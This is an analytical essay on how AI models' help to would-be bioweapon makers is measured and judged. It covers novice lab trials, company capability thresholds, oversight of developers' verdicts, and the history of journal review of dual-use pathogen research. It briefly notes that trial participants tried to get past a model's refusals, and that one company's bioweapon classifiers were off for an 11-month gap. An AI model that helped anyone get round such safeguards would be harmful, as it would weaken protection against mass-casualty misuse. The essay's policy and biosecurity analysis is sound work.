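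Written tests also require text, which is what a language model produces. Suppose a model answers 60% of a test's questions correctly and a novice working alone answers 15%. A novice who copies every answer from the model will quadruple their score without understanding any of the answers. Copying isn't enough in a laboratory, where somebody has to turn the answer into a series of physical actions.

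People in a laboratory also have to ask the right questions. Experts write the questions in most biology tests, with the correct terms and the relevant facts. A novice whose cells are dying may not notice, and may not know which details to give the model or whether its reply makes sense. Hong and colleagues suggest this partly explains the gap, and the participants' opinions are consistent with it. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what a technique looks like.

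A later analysis of the novices' conversations with the models complicates the view that a lack of tacit knowledge held them back, though the evidence above seems to support it. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) examined the choice of DNA pieces and a method for joining them, a part of the DNA task that people did entirely at a computer. The original trial had counted 56 of the 77 people with AI as choosing correctly. But many had ordered several pieces, some of them wrong, and laboratory notebooks showed which ones they finally used.

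| People with AI | Number |
|---|---|
| In the group | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice, so many participants were bound to fail before they started the lab work. An expert could have predicted these failures by reading the conversations. The models' high scores on expert-written tests were misleading in these cases because they showed little about what the models would tell a confused beginner.

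The 41% is a best case, because the people who chose correctly may also have been the most careful workers, and those who chose wrongly might have done worse in the lab even with a good plan. The figure also doesn't show that better advice would have put the AI group ahead, since the internet-only group succeeded at the same task slightly more often.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, goes further and argues that inexperience in the laboratory is a weak defence because some harmful work needs only basic skills. The cell task partly supports this. Researchers had expected it to be hard, since people usually learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of the internet-only group managed it. But fewer than one in five of that group managed either of the other two core tasks, so inexperience still kept most of them from completing all three.

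### Novices or experts?

Some critics think trials like Active Site's test the wrong people. Trained scientists can ask precise questions, recognise bad advice and finish a project that lacks only one detail, so a better model will probably help them first. By the time untrained students can complete the work, people with partial training may have had dangerous help for years. Some past attackers also had expertise. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with advanced scientific training, and the FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

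In OpenAI's 2024 study, the experts' accuracy rose more than three times as much as the students'. That appears to support this view, but the comparison is unfair because the two groups used different versions of GPT-4. The experts had a special version that answered risky questions directly, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get past its refusals. OpenAI also warned that its student group was older and better educated than it had intended.

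The main reply is that there are far more novices, and small gains for many people can add up to more than large gains for a few. Nobody has good figures for how many people in either group would try to cause harm, so this reply doesn't settle which group matters more. But a gain too small to detect in any realistic trial of novices could still matter if enough novices tried to cause harm.

Starting with novices is also practical because people with almost no laboratory experience are fairly alike, so random assignment gives balanced groups. Experts may range from a recent graduate to a professor with 20 years in virology. Researchers could therefore give each expert two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, and compare that person's two results, much as Zhang and colleagues did with their ten novices. Half the experts would start with AI, in case people do better on the second task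 because they have practised.

A post by one of the trial's co-authors at METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, accepts much of the criticism. It describes the trial as a direct test of a single threat, a novice who uses AI to do laboratory work they otherwise could not do. It also calls for pilot studies to begin now on how much AI helps experts. Such studies will be harder to run because experts are difficult to recruit, success in new research is harder to define than success in an established procedure, and research on dangerous topics needs stricter oversight.

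Trials of novices are a poor early warning, but they are still needed to find out how many people a model could make dangerous. They also measure the baseline, which is what novices can do with the internet alone. Experts disagreed widely about this before Active Site's trial, and the answer depends little on which model is newest.

### Stand-in tasks, unpractised users and newer models

No ethical trial can ask people to make a weapon, so researchers choose harmless tasks that need similar skills. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the work and split it into separate parts. Its participants never had to find equipment or carry the results of one stage into the next, as they would in a real project, so 6.6% is a poor estimate of how often novices would succeed at one.

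It is harder to say whether this distorts the difference between the groups. Ho and Berg note that laboratory trials can overestimate uplift if the tasks are too simple or the researchers provide facilities that a real attacker would lack. The trials can also underestimate it, since an attacker might work longer and be more determined than a volunteer. Active Site's rules probably favoured the AI group in one respect, because participants could not send emails or post questions on forums. This left people without AI with nobody to ask, while the AI group could ask a model at any time.

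Participants were also new to using AI for this kind of work. Everyone took a four-hour course before the trial, and the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of that group never uploaded an image. That seems a missed opportunity, since so much laboratory work depends on what things look like. The METR post suggests that practised users might have gained more. The trial's data offer little support for this so far, because people who used the models more or uploaded more images in the cell task were not significantly more likely to succeed.

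The trial also tested models that are now more than a year old, and four leading models came out while it was running. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes that misled participants and handle badly written questions better. The researchers expect future trials to find greater uplift. They may well be right, but better written advice does not by itself show that people can do more with it. Strong written answers also led most forecasters to expect greater uplift from the 2025 models than the laboratory trial found.

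Most of the public evidence on 2026 models still comes from studies of written plans, including Anthropic's trials of Mythos Preview and the studies by Amazon and Reflection AI. Reflection AI says that its small trial was not statistically significant and could not measure laboratory skill or show whether a plan would work. The company has begun laboratory trials for more capable models but has not yet reported results.

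Finding people to run laboratory trials is a bigger obstacle than paying for them. Active Site's trial took four people more than a year, and METR puts its cost at $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million it gives for LAB-Bench, a widely used written test of biology skills. The post proposes a large trial about every six months, to check whether the quicker tests that companies run on each new model are measuring the right thing. That would work for a model that a company can restrict later if a trial shows serious uplift, but if anyone can download the model, as with Reflection AI's Beam, people could already have copies by the time the result arrived.

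## How companies and governments decide when the evidence is unclear

By the planned release date, a company may have high scores on written tests, a small trial showing a modest gain, conflicting opinions from several experts, and no laboratory result for the model. It still has to decide whether the model has reached a capability threshold and so needs stronger safeguards. People weigh this evidence together, usually without a formula.

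### The thresholds and who applies them

Anthropic has two chemical and biological thresholds, called CB-1 and CB-2 in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. OpenAI's thresholds are in its *Preparedness Framework*, and Google DeepMind's single threshold is in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version).

| Company | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | Who decides and who reviews |
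|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon | CB-2: the model could functionally replace the rare expert talent needed to develop new weapons | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide; a trust and outside reviewers can examine the risk reports |
| OpenAI | High: the model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats | Critical: the model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could do the whole job without people | Company leaders decide on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group; a board committee oversees them |
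| Google DeepMind | CBRN uplift 1: the model gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale | None | Internal governance bodies, such as the company's AGI Safety Council, review the findings and approve the response |

None of these descriptions includes a number. If a model raised beginners' success at repairing a watch from 20% to 35%, two readers could disagree about whether the help was meaningful, and both would be applying the wording correctly. The thresholds also measure different things. CB-1 describes what a model can do for one person, while Google DeepMind's measure of expected harm also depends on how many people would try. The same trial result could therefore put a model over one company's threshold and not another's.

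Anthropic (2026) also changed the wording of its threshold for new weapons in May 2026, to match more closely the threat it was worried about. In its February report, that threat was a moderately resourced group, possibly with experts, making a new weapon. By September, the question was whether a model could stand in for scarce experts. The newer wording is easier to test, but a "no" in September does not mean quite the same thing as one in February.

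### Showing danger and ruling it out

A company can require proof that a model is dangerous before adding safeguards, or proof that it is safe before leaving them off. These rules lead to opposite decisions only when the evidence is too weak to prove either.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model can guide a beginner through a watch repair, and gives it an easy written quiz. Of the models that have this ability, 95% would pass, but so would 50% of those that lack it. Before giving the quiz, the evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that the model has the ability.

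| Quiz result | Calculation (odds) | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | 0.43 × (0.05 ÷ 0.50) = 0.043 | about 4% |
| Pass | 0.43 × (0.95 ÷ 0.50) = 0.81 | about 45% |

Failing the test is close to conclusive evidence that a model lacks the ability. After a pass, the evaluator puts the chance that the model has the ability at 45%, which is too uncertain to show that it does or to rule it out. The model then needs extra safeguards under the second rule but not under the first. As models improve, more of them pass all the easy tests and end up in this uncertain range.

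Trials can also leave the evidence unclear. Active Site's laboratory trial found no gain from AI but could not exclude a doubling of the success rate. A company could treat that result as reassuring if it needed proof of danger, but not if it needed proof of safety.

### Two precautionary decisions in 2025

Anthropic faced this problem in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force, a model could keep the ordinary safeguards only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, so the burden of proof was on whoever wanted to leave the stronger safeguards off. The relevant threshold at that time was significantly helping people with a basic science background to obtain, make or use a weapon. Anthropic did not find that Opus 4 had crossed it, but could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. It therefore applied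 its stronger ASL-3 safeguards, which include the classifiers.

Anthropic was less strict about whether those safeguards were good enough. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains that nobody could quantify the risk from solid real-world statistics. The company therefore took a qualitative approach. It tried to identify the most likely ways AI could help someone get and use such a weapon, and to put significant obstacles in those paths. It acknowledged that its policy could be read more strictly, as requiring it to cover every path, however unlikely, or to have safeguards that never fail, but it rejected both readings as disproportionate.

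Much then depended on which paths were most likely. After consulting Deloitte, SecureBio and others, Anthropic assumed that a non-expert would need dozens of exchanges over weeks or months. It provisionally left out of its main analysis the possibility that someone could quickly get a useful plan and carry it out alone, though it admitted that it had no confident view of how likely this was. It also measured added harm against the tools available in 2023, while OpenAI's baseline was 2021. Anthropic therefore required strong evidence before leaving safeguards off, but accepted informed judgment as evidence that the safeguards would work.

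In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, a product that could browse the web and carry out tasks, as having High capability in biology. It said this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Precaution made sense in both cases, because a company can loosen safeguards later. But "cannot rule out" covers everything from a 5% chance to a 95% chance. Once models pass every easy test, the phrase applies to each new model, and a government that reads it learns little about how worried the company is.

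### The verdicts of 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated both its models' abilities and the risk remaining after safeguards. It rated that risk "very low but not negligible" for known weapons and low, with substantial uncertainty, for new ones. The report covers both the risk that Anthropic's systems add to that from other developers' systems and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. In a crowded market, the added risk could be close to zero for every company even if the risk in the second case were high. Assessing added risk is like using a baseline that includes rival chatbots, so the second assessment is a necessary check on it.

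According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's August report downgraded the February verdict and disclosed that the bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors during an 11-month gap. When a risk rating takes account of safeguards, its accuracy depends on how well the company knows where they are running.

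In its September system cards, Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 to be above CB-1 and below CB-2. It held that judgment "with some uncertainty" for Mythos 5.1. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reached the same judgment for that model because it differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying for CB-2.

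Specific weaknesses in a model are better evidence that it falls below a threshold than a lack of proof that it has crossed one. But in 2025, uncertainty about the lower threshold was enough for Anthropic to treat Opus 4 as if it might have crossed it, while in 2026 Anthropic treated the higher threshold as not crossed despite some uncertainty. The verdict on Opus 5.5 also relies on the one for Mythos 5.1, so a mistake about Mythos 5.1 would probably carry over to Opus 5.5.

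The distinction may matter less for safeguards than it appears to. Opus 5.5 has the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic has committed to at least ASL-3 protection at both chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

Companies can now also decide who gets which version of a model, not just whether to release it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) describes a single model in two forms. Fable is for everyone and has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while Mythos is for vetted organisations.

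Three weeks later, on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). He explained that "they were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). In that passage, he did not distinguish biology classifiers from cybersecurity ones. The same essay announced a separate decision to delay training the next model by at least six weeks (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

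The release pause depends on how good the classifiers are, and Anthropic will decide for itself when they are good enough to end it. A company could release a model it is certain is above CB-1 because the classifier is good, or hold back a model of uncertain ability because the classifier is poor.

### What STREAM asks companies to disclose

Outsiders can assess such decisions only if companies publish how they reached them. The STREAM standard by McCaslin and colleagues contains 28 criteria for reporting a chemical or biological benchmark, covering everything from the threat a test relates to through to the company's conclusion. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for partial compliance. The criteria on graders depend on who did the grading:

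| If people graded the answers | If a model graded the answers |
|---|---|
| Who the graders were | Which model it was, and how the company modified it |
| How they graded | How the automated grading worked |
| How far they agreed with one another | Whether anyone compared it with human graders or other automated ones |

A company must also describe how it created the grading criteria and checked their quality. For full credit, it must say which scores would indicate that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether it chose those scores before running the test. In the standard's invented example, a score below 60%, the level of human novices, is strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill, but a higher score is only minor evidence that it has the skill, much as with the watch quiz.

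Other criteria concern the final decision. Companies should state what evidence would have changed their conclusion, how long they had to interpret the results before deployment, and whether there were notable disagreements about what the results meant. If a company doesn't report disagreements, readers can't tell whether "we judge" describes a unanimous view or a narrow majority.

STREAM rates how tests are reported, and McCaslin and colleagues warn against using it to judge whether a model is safe. A company could earn full marks by honestly reporting a bad test. For example, it has to report how far its graders agreed, but STREAM sets no minimum, so a kappa of 0.2 would meet the criterion just as well as 0.8 would. The first version is designed for benchmarks and gives only preliminary guidance on uplift trials, which often matter more in close cases. Even so, no single model report has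 met all its criteria, according to Gupta and colleagues.

### A formal test for crossing a threshold

Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, proposed in July 2026 to replace part of the holistic judgment with fixed rules. An evaluator first defines who counts as a non-expert and which weapons and stages of an attack the study covers. The company concludes that the model gives uplift only if the results then pass all of these tests:

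| Test | What it takes to pass |
|---|---|
| Material uplift | On at least one measure, scores rise significantly and by a tenth of the scale, both for new plans and for revised ones |
| Expert-level instruction | Experts rate at least 10% of the plans made with the model as equal to expert teaching |
| Practical instruction | More than 70% of the plans involved at least one technical instruction from the model |
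| Reliability | Experts' average estimates of success exceed marks based on real historical attempts |

In Amazon's study of a pre-release model, only the radiological domain passed all four tests. The chemical domain passed one of the two parts of the reliability test, and the biological domain passed neither.

Fixed rules make it harder for a company to explain away a bad result, and other people can apply them to the same data. But some of these rules filter out very little. The practical instruction test counts a conversation if one reply contains both a word from a list such as "steps" or "procedure" and a word from a list of scientific terms that includes "gram", so many bread recipes would qualify. Every domain scored at least 96%, so the test did not distinguish between them.

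The uplift rule also puts the burden of proof on whoever suspects danger. If a model's true effect on some measure is exactly a tenth of the scale, about half of all trials will find a smaller effect by chance. The rule requires a finding of at least a tenth for both new plans and revised plans. If the two results were independent, only about a quarter of trials would meet both requirements, even before any test of statistical significance. Using many measures gives a study more chances to detect a dangerous model, but correcting for multiple comparisons removes some of that advantage. A company could make its model look safer by running a smaller study.

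An evaluator could reverse the rule and clear a model only if the whole confidence interval for its effect lay below a tenth of the scale. A small study would then count against the company, because its interval would usually be too wide to fit below that limit. In practice, Amazon did not wait for every test to be met, and says it also added safeguards where results only approached the thresholds.

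The 10% and 70% cut-offs still depend on judgment. The researchers chose them after discussion with experts and expect to recalibrate them as models improve. Their participants had only a little relevant training, so the method as they ran it cannot show whether a model has reached CB-2 or OpenAI's Critical level, which concern expert-level help.

### What outsiders can check

Outside evaluators can question a model before release, run their own tests and report problems while there is time to fix them, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio had only a few days, which was too little time for a trial with people. Anthropic has gone further by embedding evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture, who have "employee-like access" to its models, according to Johnson. Evaluators inside the company can more easily notice that a filter is off or that staff dispute a verdict, which outsiders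 could not learn by questioning the model.

Outside reviewers can also assess Anthropic's risk reports. Since April 2026, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its directors, has been able to request such a review and has had to approve the reviewers the company chooses. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July covers how the company selects reviewers, what access they get and what their review should contain. These are still the company's own rules, and it has changed them several times this year.

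In some places, regulators can compel companies to provide information. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request technical access, including to source code. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could therefore regrade a sample of answers or check whether a filter works as the company described. It would still need biologists and chemists to grade the answers, which is presumably one reason it hired SecureBio.

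The AI Act does not specify how much uplift is too much, so the Commission will have to interpret evidence much as companies do. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments, including the role of outside evaluators, but it lets the developers set their own thresholds.

### Companies as judges of their own models

The obvious objection is that companies judge the danger of their own products, using thresholds they wrote and tests they chose, and lose sales if they wrongly conclude that a product is dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues recall that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for years before withdrawing the drug. Anthropic's February report shows a subtler problem. The company concluded that its work passed a cost-benefit test for society, and it counted staying in a position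 to do beneficial things as one of the benefits. An outside judge might give that benefit less weight.

Caution can also benefit a company financially. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% after Amodei's announcement. But this was one morning's trading, less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, and it is weak evidence of how Anthropic would act if caution cost it money.

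Companies can argue that only they are able to judge these answers, because they hold the unreleased models, the versions without safeguards, the records of what users ask and much of the hazardous test material. Sharing any of these more widely creates its own risks. Staff who have tested every previous model may also notice a change that an outside tester would miss.

This is a strong argument for companies running the tests, but a weaker one for letting them alone decide what the results mean. An outsider doesn't need a copy of the model to read an expert's report, regrade 50 answers in a secure room or approve a cut-off before testing begins. The US nuclear weapons agency and Anthropic built a classifier together without sharing their secrets with each other. The 11-month gap in the bioweapon filters supports both sides. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its own report, which suggests candour.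 But it had published a reassuring risk rating in February, and readers couldn't check whether the filters behind that rating were switched on everywhere.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that would go beyond what Anthropic does voluntarily. It would include risk assessments, auditing, embedded evaluators, and mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license. Evaluators now depend on the company for access and often for their fees, a weakness that government licensing would remove. The agencies would still have to find experts and decide whether to require proof of danger or proof of safety.

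## What decades of publication review show

Scientific journal editors have made similar decisions for more than 20 years. When they receive a paper on a dangerous pathogen, they must decide whether publishing it would help someone cause harm, and they rarely have a trial or test score as evidence.

### The editors' statement and the Fink report

After the anthrax letters of 2001, scientists and politicians asked whether research journals might be helping terrorists. In January 2003, journal editors met scientists and government officials in Washington, and 32 people signed the *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003). Nearly all of them agreed that some information is too dangerous to publish, although they could not yet capture it "with lists or definitions". Under the statement, if an editor concludes that a paper's potential harm outweighs its benefits to society, the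 authors should change it or the journal should not publish it.

The signatories also promised to publish enough detail for other scientists to reproduce a result. These promises conflict in hard cases, because a stranger can copy an experiment from the same details a colleague needs to check it.

A committee led by the geneticist Gerald Fink, one of the signatories, did write a list. In the National Academies' *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report (2004), the committee recommended a review of any experiment that would:

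- make a vaccine ineffective
- make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs
- make a pathogen more harmful, or a harmless microbe harmful
- help a pathogen spread
- change which species it can infect
- help it escape diagnosis or detection
- help someone turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon

The committee wanted these experiments reviewed rather than forbidden. The researcher would declare them, a local biosafety committee would weigh benefits against dangers, and a national committee would take the difficult cases. This review would happen before the work began, because researchers have often told colleagues about their results long before a paper reaches a journal. The committee relied on the journals to judge the papers themselves. It feared that a vague official category of "sensitive" research would discourage useful defensive work, which it considered a greater risk than an occasional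 dangerous publication.

The list has the same weakness as a classifier's scope. It is defined by hazardous subjects, so a result that every specialist expected qualifies as easily as a surprising one. It also covers only microbes and their products, which leaves out most of chemistry.

The US government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) on the committee's advice. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences*, the board saw that almost any biology could count as dual-use, so it defined a narrower class, "dual use research of concern", for research whose results someone could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture or the environment.

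### From editor to specialist to decision

The American Society for Microbiology, which publishes 16 journals, has one of the best-documented review processes. *Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023) describes its several parallel checks, which are followed by review at higher levels.

| Step | Who judges | What they look for |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Software | Worrying words and phrases, including the names of the agents that the US government regulates most strictly |
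| Peer review | Specialist referees | Signs that someone could misuse the work |
| Escalation | The editor-in-chief | Whether the concern is serious |
| Expert review | A committee that includes current and former NSABB members | Whether to publish, and in what form |

A referee with concerns ticks a box on the review form, which alerts the editor. *Science Editor* reports that *Science* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* also ask authors to flag their own work if it may be of concern, and that outside security experts may then comment on it.

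Publication review works much like the review of a flagged chatbot exchange, with an automatic screen first and a few experts at the end. However, the referees of a virology paper are normally virologists, so domain experts read every manuscript that goes to review, whether or not the software has flagged it. No AI company could have experts read all of its users' conversations.

Harris (2016), a security scholar at the University of Maryland, cites a 2011 survey in which only 11 of 127 journal editors said their journal had a written policy on dual-use papers. Nine in ten of the journals without a policy had no plans to write one, although nearly three-quarters of the editors accepted a responsibility to consider biosecurity. *One Study, Two Paths* mentions an editor who had handled dual-use manuscripts without having heard the term "dual-use".

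### How few papers editors flag or refuse

Rappert (2014), in *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, collected most of the published counts. The Wellcome Trust is a British research funder, so its figures in the table are for grant applications.

| Reviewer | Period | Submissions | Flagged | Refused on security grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Society for Microbiology | After 2003 | 16,000 (a sample) | 3 | 0 |
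| Nature Publishing Group | 2005–2008 | 74,000 | 28 | 0 |
| Wellcome Trust | To the end of 2006 | – | 3 | 0 |
| Wellcome Trust | 2009 to early 2014 | – | 2 | 0 |

The Nature journals flagged about one biology paper in 2,600, and the microbiology society sent about one paper in 5,300 for extra review. Anthropic's classifier would have refused one query in 2,000, but most of the queries it screened had nothing to do with biology. Editors therefore flag a far smaller share of the biology they see than the classifier would have refused.

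Harris knew of two papers, one on smallpox and one modelling anthrax attacks, that editors had turned down because they could not agree with the authors on what to remove. The smallpox paper's author published it elsewhere, so the refusal only delayed the information.

Harris also describes two 2013 papers on a newly discovered botulinum toxin. The authors agreed to leave out its genetic sequence. At the time, nobody knew of an antitoxin that worked against it. Scientists later found that existing antitoxins did, so the danger was smaller than the authors and editors had thought. Their decision was still reasonable given the evidence they had, and withholding one sequence for a while did little harm.

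Low counts could mean that dangerous papers are rare or that editors fail to recognise them. The National Academy of Sciences concluded that nobody could tell which, because no organisation collects figures on refusals and changes across journals. The zeros, like the nuclear classifier's lack of false positives, are weak evidence. Editors who refused 10% of flagged papers in the long run would still have about a 5% chance of refusing none of 28 (0.9²⁸).

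Rappert suggests several reasons why reviewers find so little. They judge each paper alone, and since most papers add only a little to earlier work, it is easy to argue that the dangerous step came earlier. Few practising scientists know much about weapons or the people who might want them. Reviewers also tend to assume that research will bring benefits but demand evidence of risk, which puts the burden of proof on whoever is worried. Anthropic applied the opposite rule to Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

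Some filtering happens before anyone submits a paper. In a 2007 survey of American scientists, nearly one in six said they had changed their research in some way because of worries about bioterrorism. Only 16% of those invited completed the survey, and worried scientists may have been more likely to reply, but the answers suggest that many decisions scientists make privately are missing from journals' counts.

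A more basic problem, according to Harris, is that everyone in the process has a reason to favour publication. Researchers need papers for their careers, members of university committees may one day need a colleague's approval, and editors see restrictions as an attack on open science. Funders may be reluctant to restrict work they paid for, and the NSABB depends on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of the research.

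### The bird flu papers

In autumn 2011, the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review two papers on NIH-funded research into H5N1 bird flu, a virus that rarely infects people but often kills those it does infect. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had sent one to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had sent the other to *Nature*. Both groups wanted to know whether the virus could become able to spread through the air between mammals.

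The board advised the journals to publish the conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. In an article reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), its members said that they had been unanimous and that biology had no precedent for such advice. They judged that the harm from full publication exceeded the benefits. The advice was not binding, but the government accepted it and the journals held the papers back.

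The plan depended on giving the missing details to scientists and health officials who needed them. The government began working on a secure way to do this, but those involved in the discussions concluded that it would take a long time, if it was possible at all. That left full publication and near-total secrecy as the only practical choices.

In February 2012, the World Health Organization (WHO) convened 22 experts, who favoured publishing both papers in full, but later. CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reported that the group included Fouchier, Kawaoka and representatives of the US institute that had funded them. The NSABB's chair, Paul Keim, and the US officials at the meeting still disagreed, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*.

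The board met again on 29 and 30 March. It had revised manuscripts, explanations from both authors, unpublished data on the virus in nature and a classified security briefing. This time it unanimously backed full publication of Kawaoka's paper. It also voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's, after some scientific clarifications.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons of both sides on Fouchier's paper.

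| Question | The 12 in favour | The 6 against |
|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon misuse the paper? | No, the data are "not immediately enabling" | Yes, the data are "immediately and directly enabling" |
| Would it help to track the virus? | Perhaps, because new field data made the results more relevant | Not soon, because monitoring systems could not yet make use of it |
| Would withholding it do harm? | Yes, it could damage international cooperation on flu | Cooperation is essential, but the benefits of publishing would come slowly |

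Both sides thought a paper should not enable anyone to build a highly dangerous virus that spread through the air between mammals. They disagreed about whether this paper already did. This was a factual question, but 18 well-informed people who had heard the same presentations could not settle it in two days.

The board's standard may also have changed. In the winter, members had weighed harms against benefits. In March, they started from strong support for open communication, with exceptions for a significant, near-term risk of direct misuse or for risks too great for any benefit to justify. A member who thought the dangers slightly outweighed the benefits would have opposed publication under the earlier test but could have supported it under the later one.

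Withholding the details could also achieve less the longer the debate went on, even if the details were as dangerous as ever. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University who thought NIH should never have funded the research, called the reversal a practical decision. In Butler and Ledford's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, he notes that much of the information was already public and that the rest would probably leak. Many flu researchers had read the papers by then.

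Michael Osterholm, a board member who had voted for Kawaoka's paper and against Fouchier's, made the sharpest criticism of the process. In a leaked letter, he argued that NIH officials had planned the March meeting in a way that produced its result. He wrote that the experts who explained how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves, and that nobody who monitored the virus in the field had tested the claim that publication would help. He called the security briefing one of the most incomplete he had ever heard. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who had also voted against Fouchier's paper, said that the letter made very valid points, according to *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) in CIDRAP News, which Osterholm's research centre publishes.

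Amy Patterson of NIH replied point by point in a letter summarised in CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). She said that the board had considered new manuscripts rather than reconsidering the old ones. She also said that she had sent members a draft agenda and found no comments from Osterholm, that officials from WHO and the US Department of Agriculture had covered field monitoring, and that many members had called the briefing thorough.

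Patterson's answer on the agenda is fairly strong, since Osterholm had a chance to object beforehand. Her reply about the conflicted experts, that the board's own members were impartial specialists, is less convincing. Osterholm had asked for an independent expert on one particular technique, and a board with broad expertise may not include one. Outsiders cannot judge the dispute over the briefing because its contents are secret.

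The health secretary and the director of NIH accepted the board's new advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in early May, and *Science* published Fouchier's after he had revised it further and obtained a Dutch export licence. The six dissenters would have stopped Fouchier's paper if any serious objection were enough to block publication.

### Drug discovery software and a warning about chemistry

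The best-known recent case in chemistry is a short 2022 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, by Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and Ekins. They wanted to warn other chemists that software for finding safe medicines could also help someone find poisons. They tested this on a computer and made nothing in a laboratory. The paper describes the exercise in general terms and does not list the molecules the software proposed.

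A journal can review only what authors submit, so scientists with hazardous results make the first decision about what to disclose. Withholding the molecules was probably an easier decision than the one about bird flu, because a chemist can understand the warning without seeing them, whereas supporters of the bird flu papers believed that health agencies needed the details to recognise a dangerous strain. Removing details works best when readers can get most of the benefit without them.

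Urbina and colleagues also suggested that developers offer such software through an online service they control, so they can refuse or withdraw access. Chatbot companies can also do this, which is not possible with a printed article.

### US rules since 2012

The bird flu dispute arose after the research was finished and the papers were written. US policy has since tried to move the judgment earlier. *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* (Gillum, Tran and colleagues, 2024) describes the policies of 2014, 2017 and 2024.

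| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| March 2012 | Federal agencies must review research they fund on 15 listed agents and toxins |
| 2014 | Universities and other institutions must review such projects themselves, using the same 15 agents and seven kinds of experiment |
| 2017 | The health department gets a separate framework for deciding whether to fund work that could create an enhanced pandemic pathogen |
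| May 2024 | A single policy covers both kinds of research |
| May 2025 | A presidential order calls for that policy to be revised or replaced |

The government issued the 2012 policy on the day the NSABB began its second review. NIH checked its projects and found fewer than ten that needed further risk management. Ebright welcomed the early reviews but saw no independent check on them, because the agencies that funded the work would also judge it. Harris later objected that a short list of agents missed dangers from other organisms, and that the rules did not apply to institutions without federal life sciences funding.

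The definition of research of concern has also changed. The 2014 policy covered results that someone could "directly" misapply. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* quotes a newer version, which covers results that someone could misapply "with no, or only minor, modification". Under the newer wording, a result can be of concern even if it needs some modification before it can be misused, but reviewers now have to decide how much modification counts as minor.

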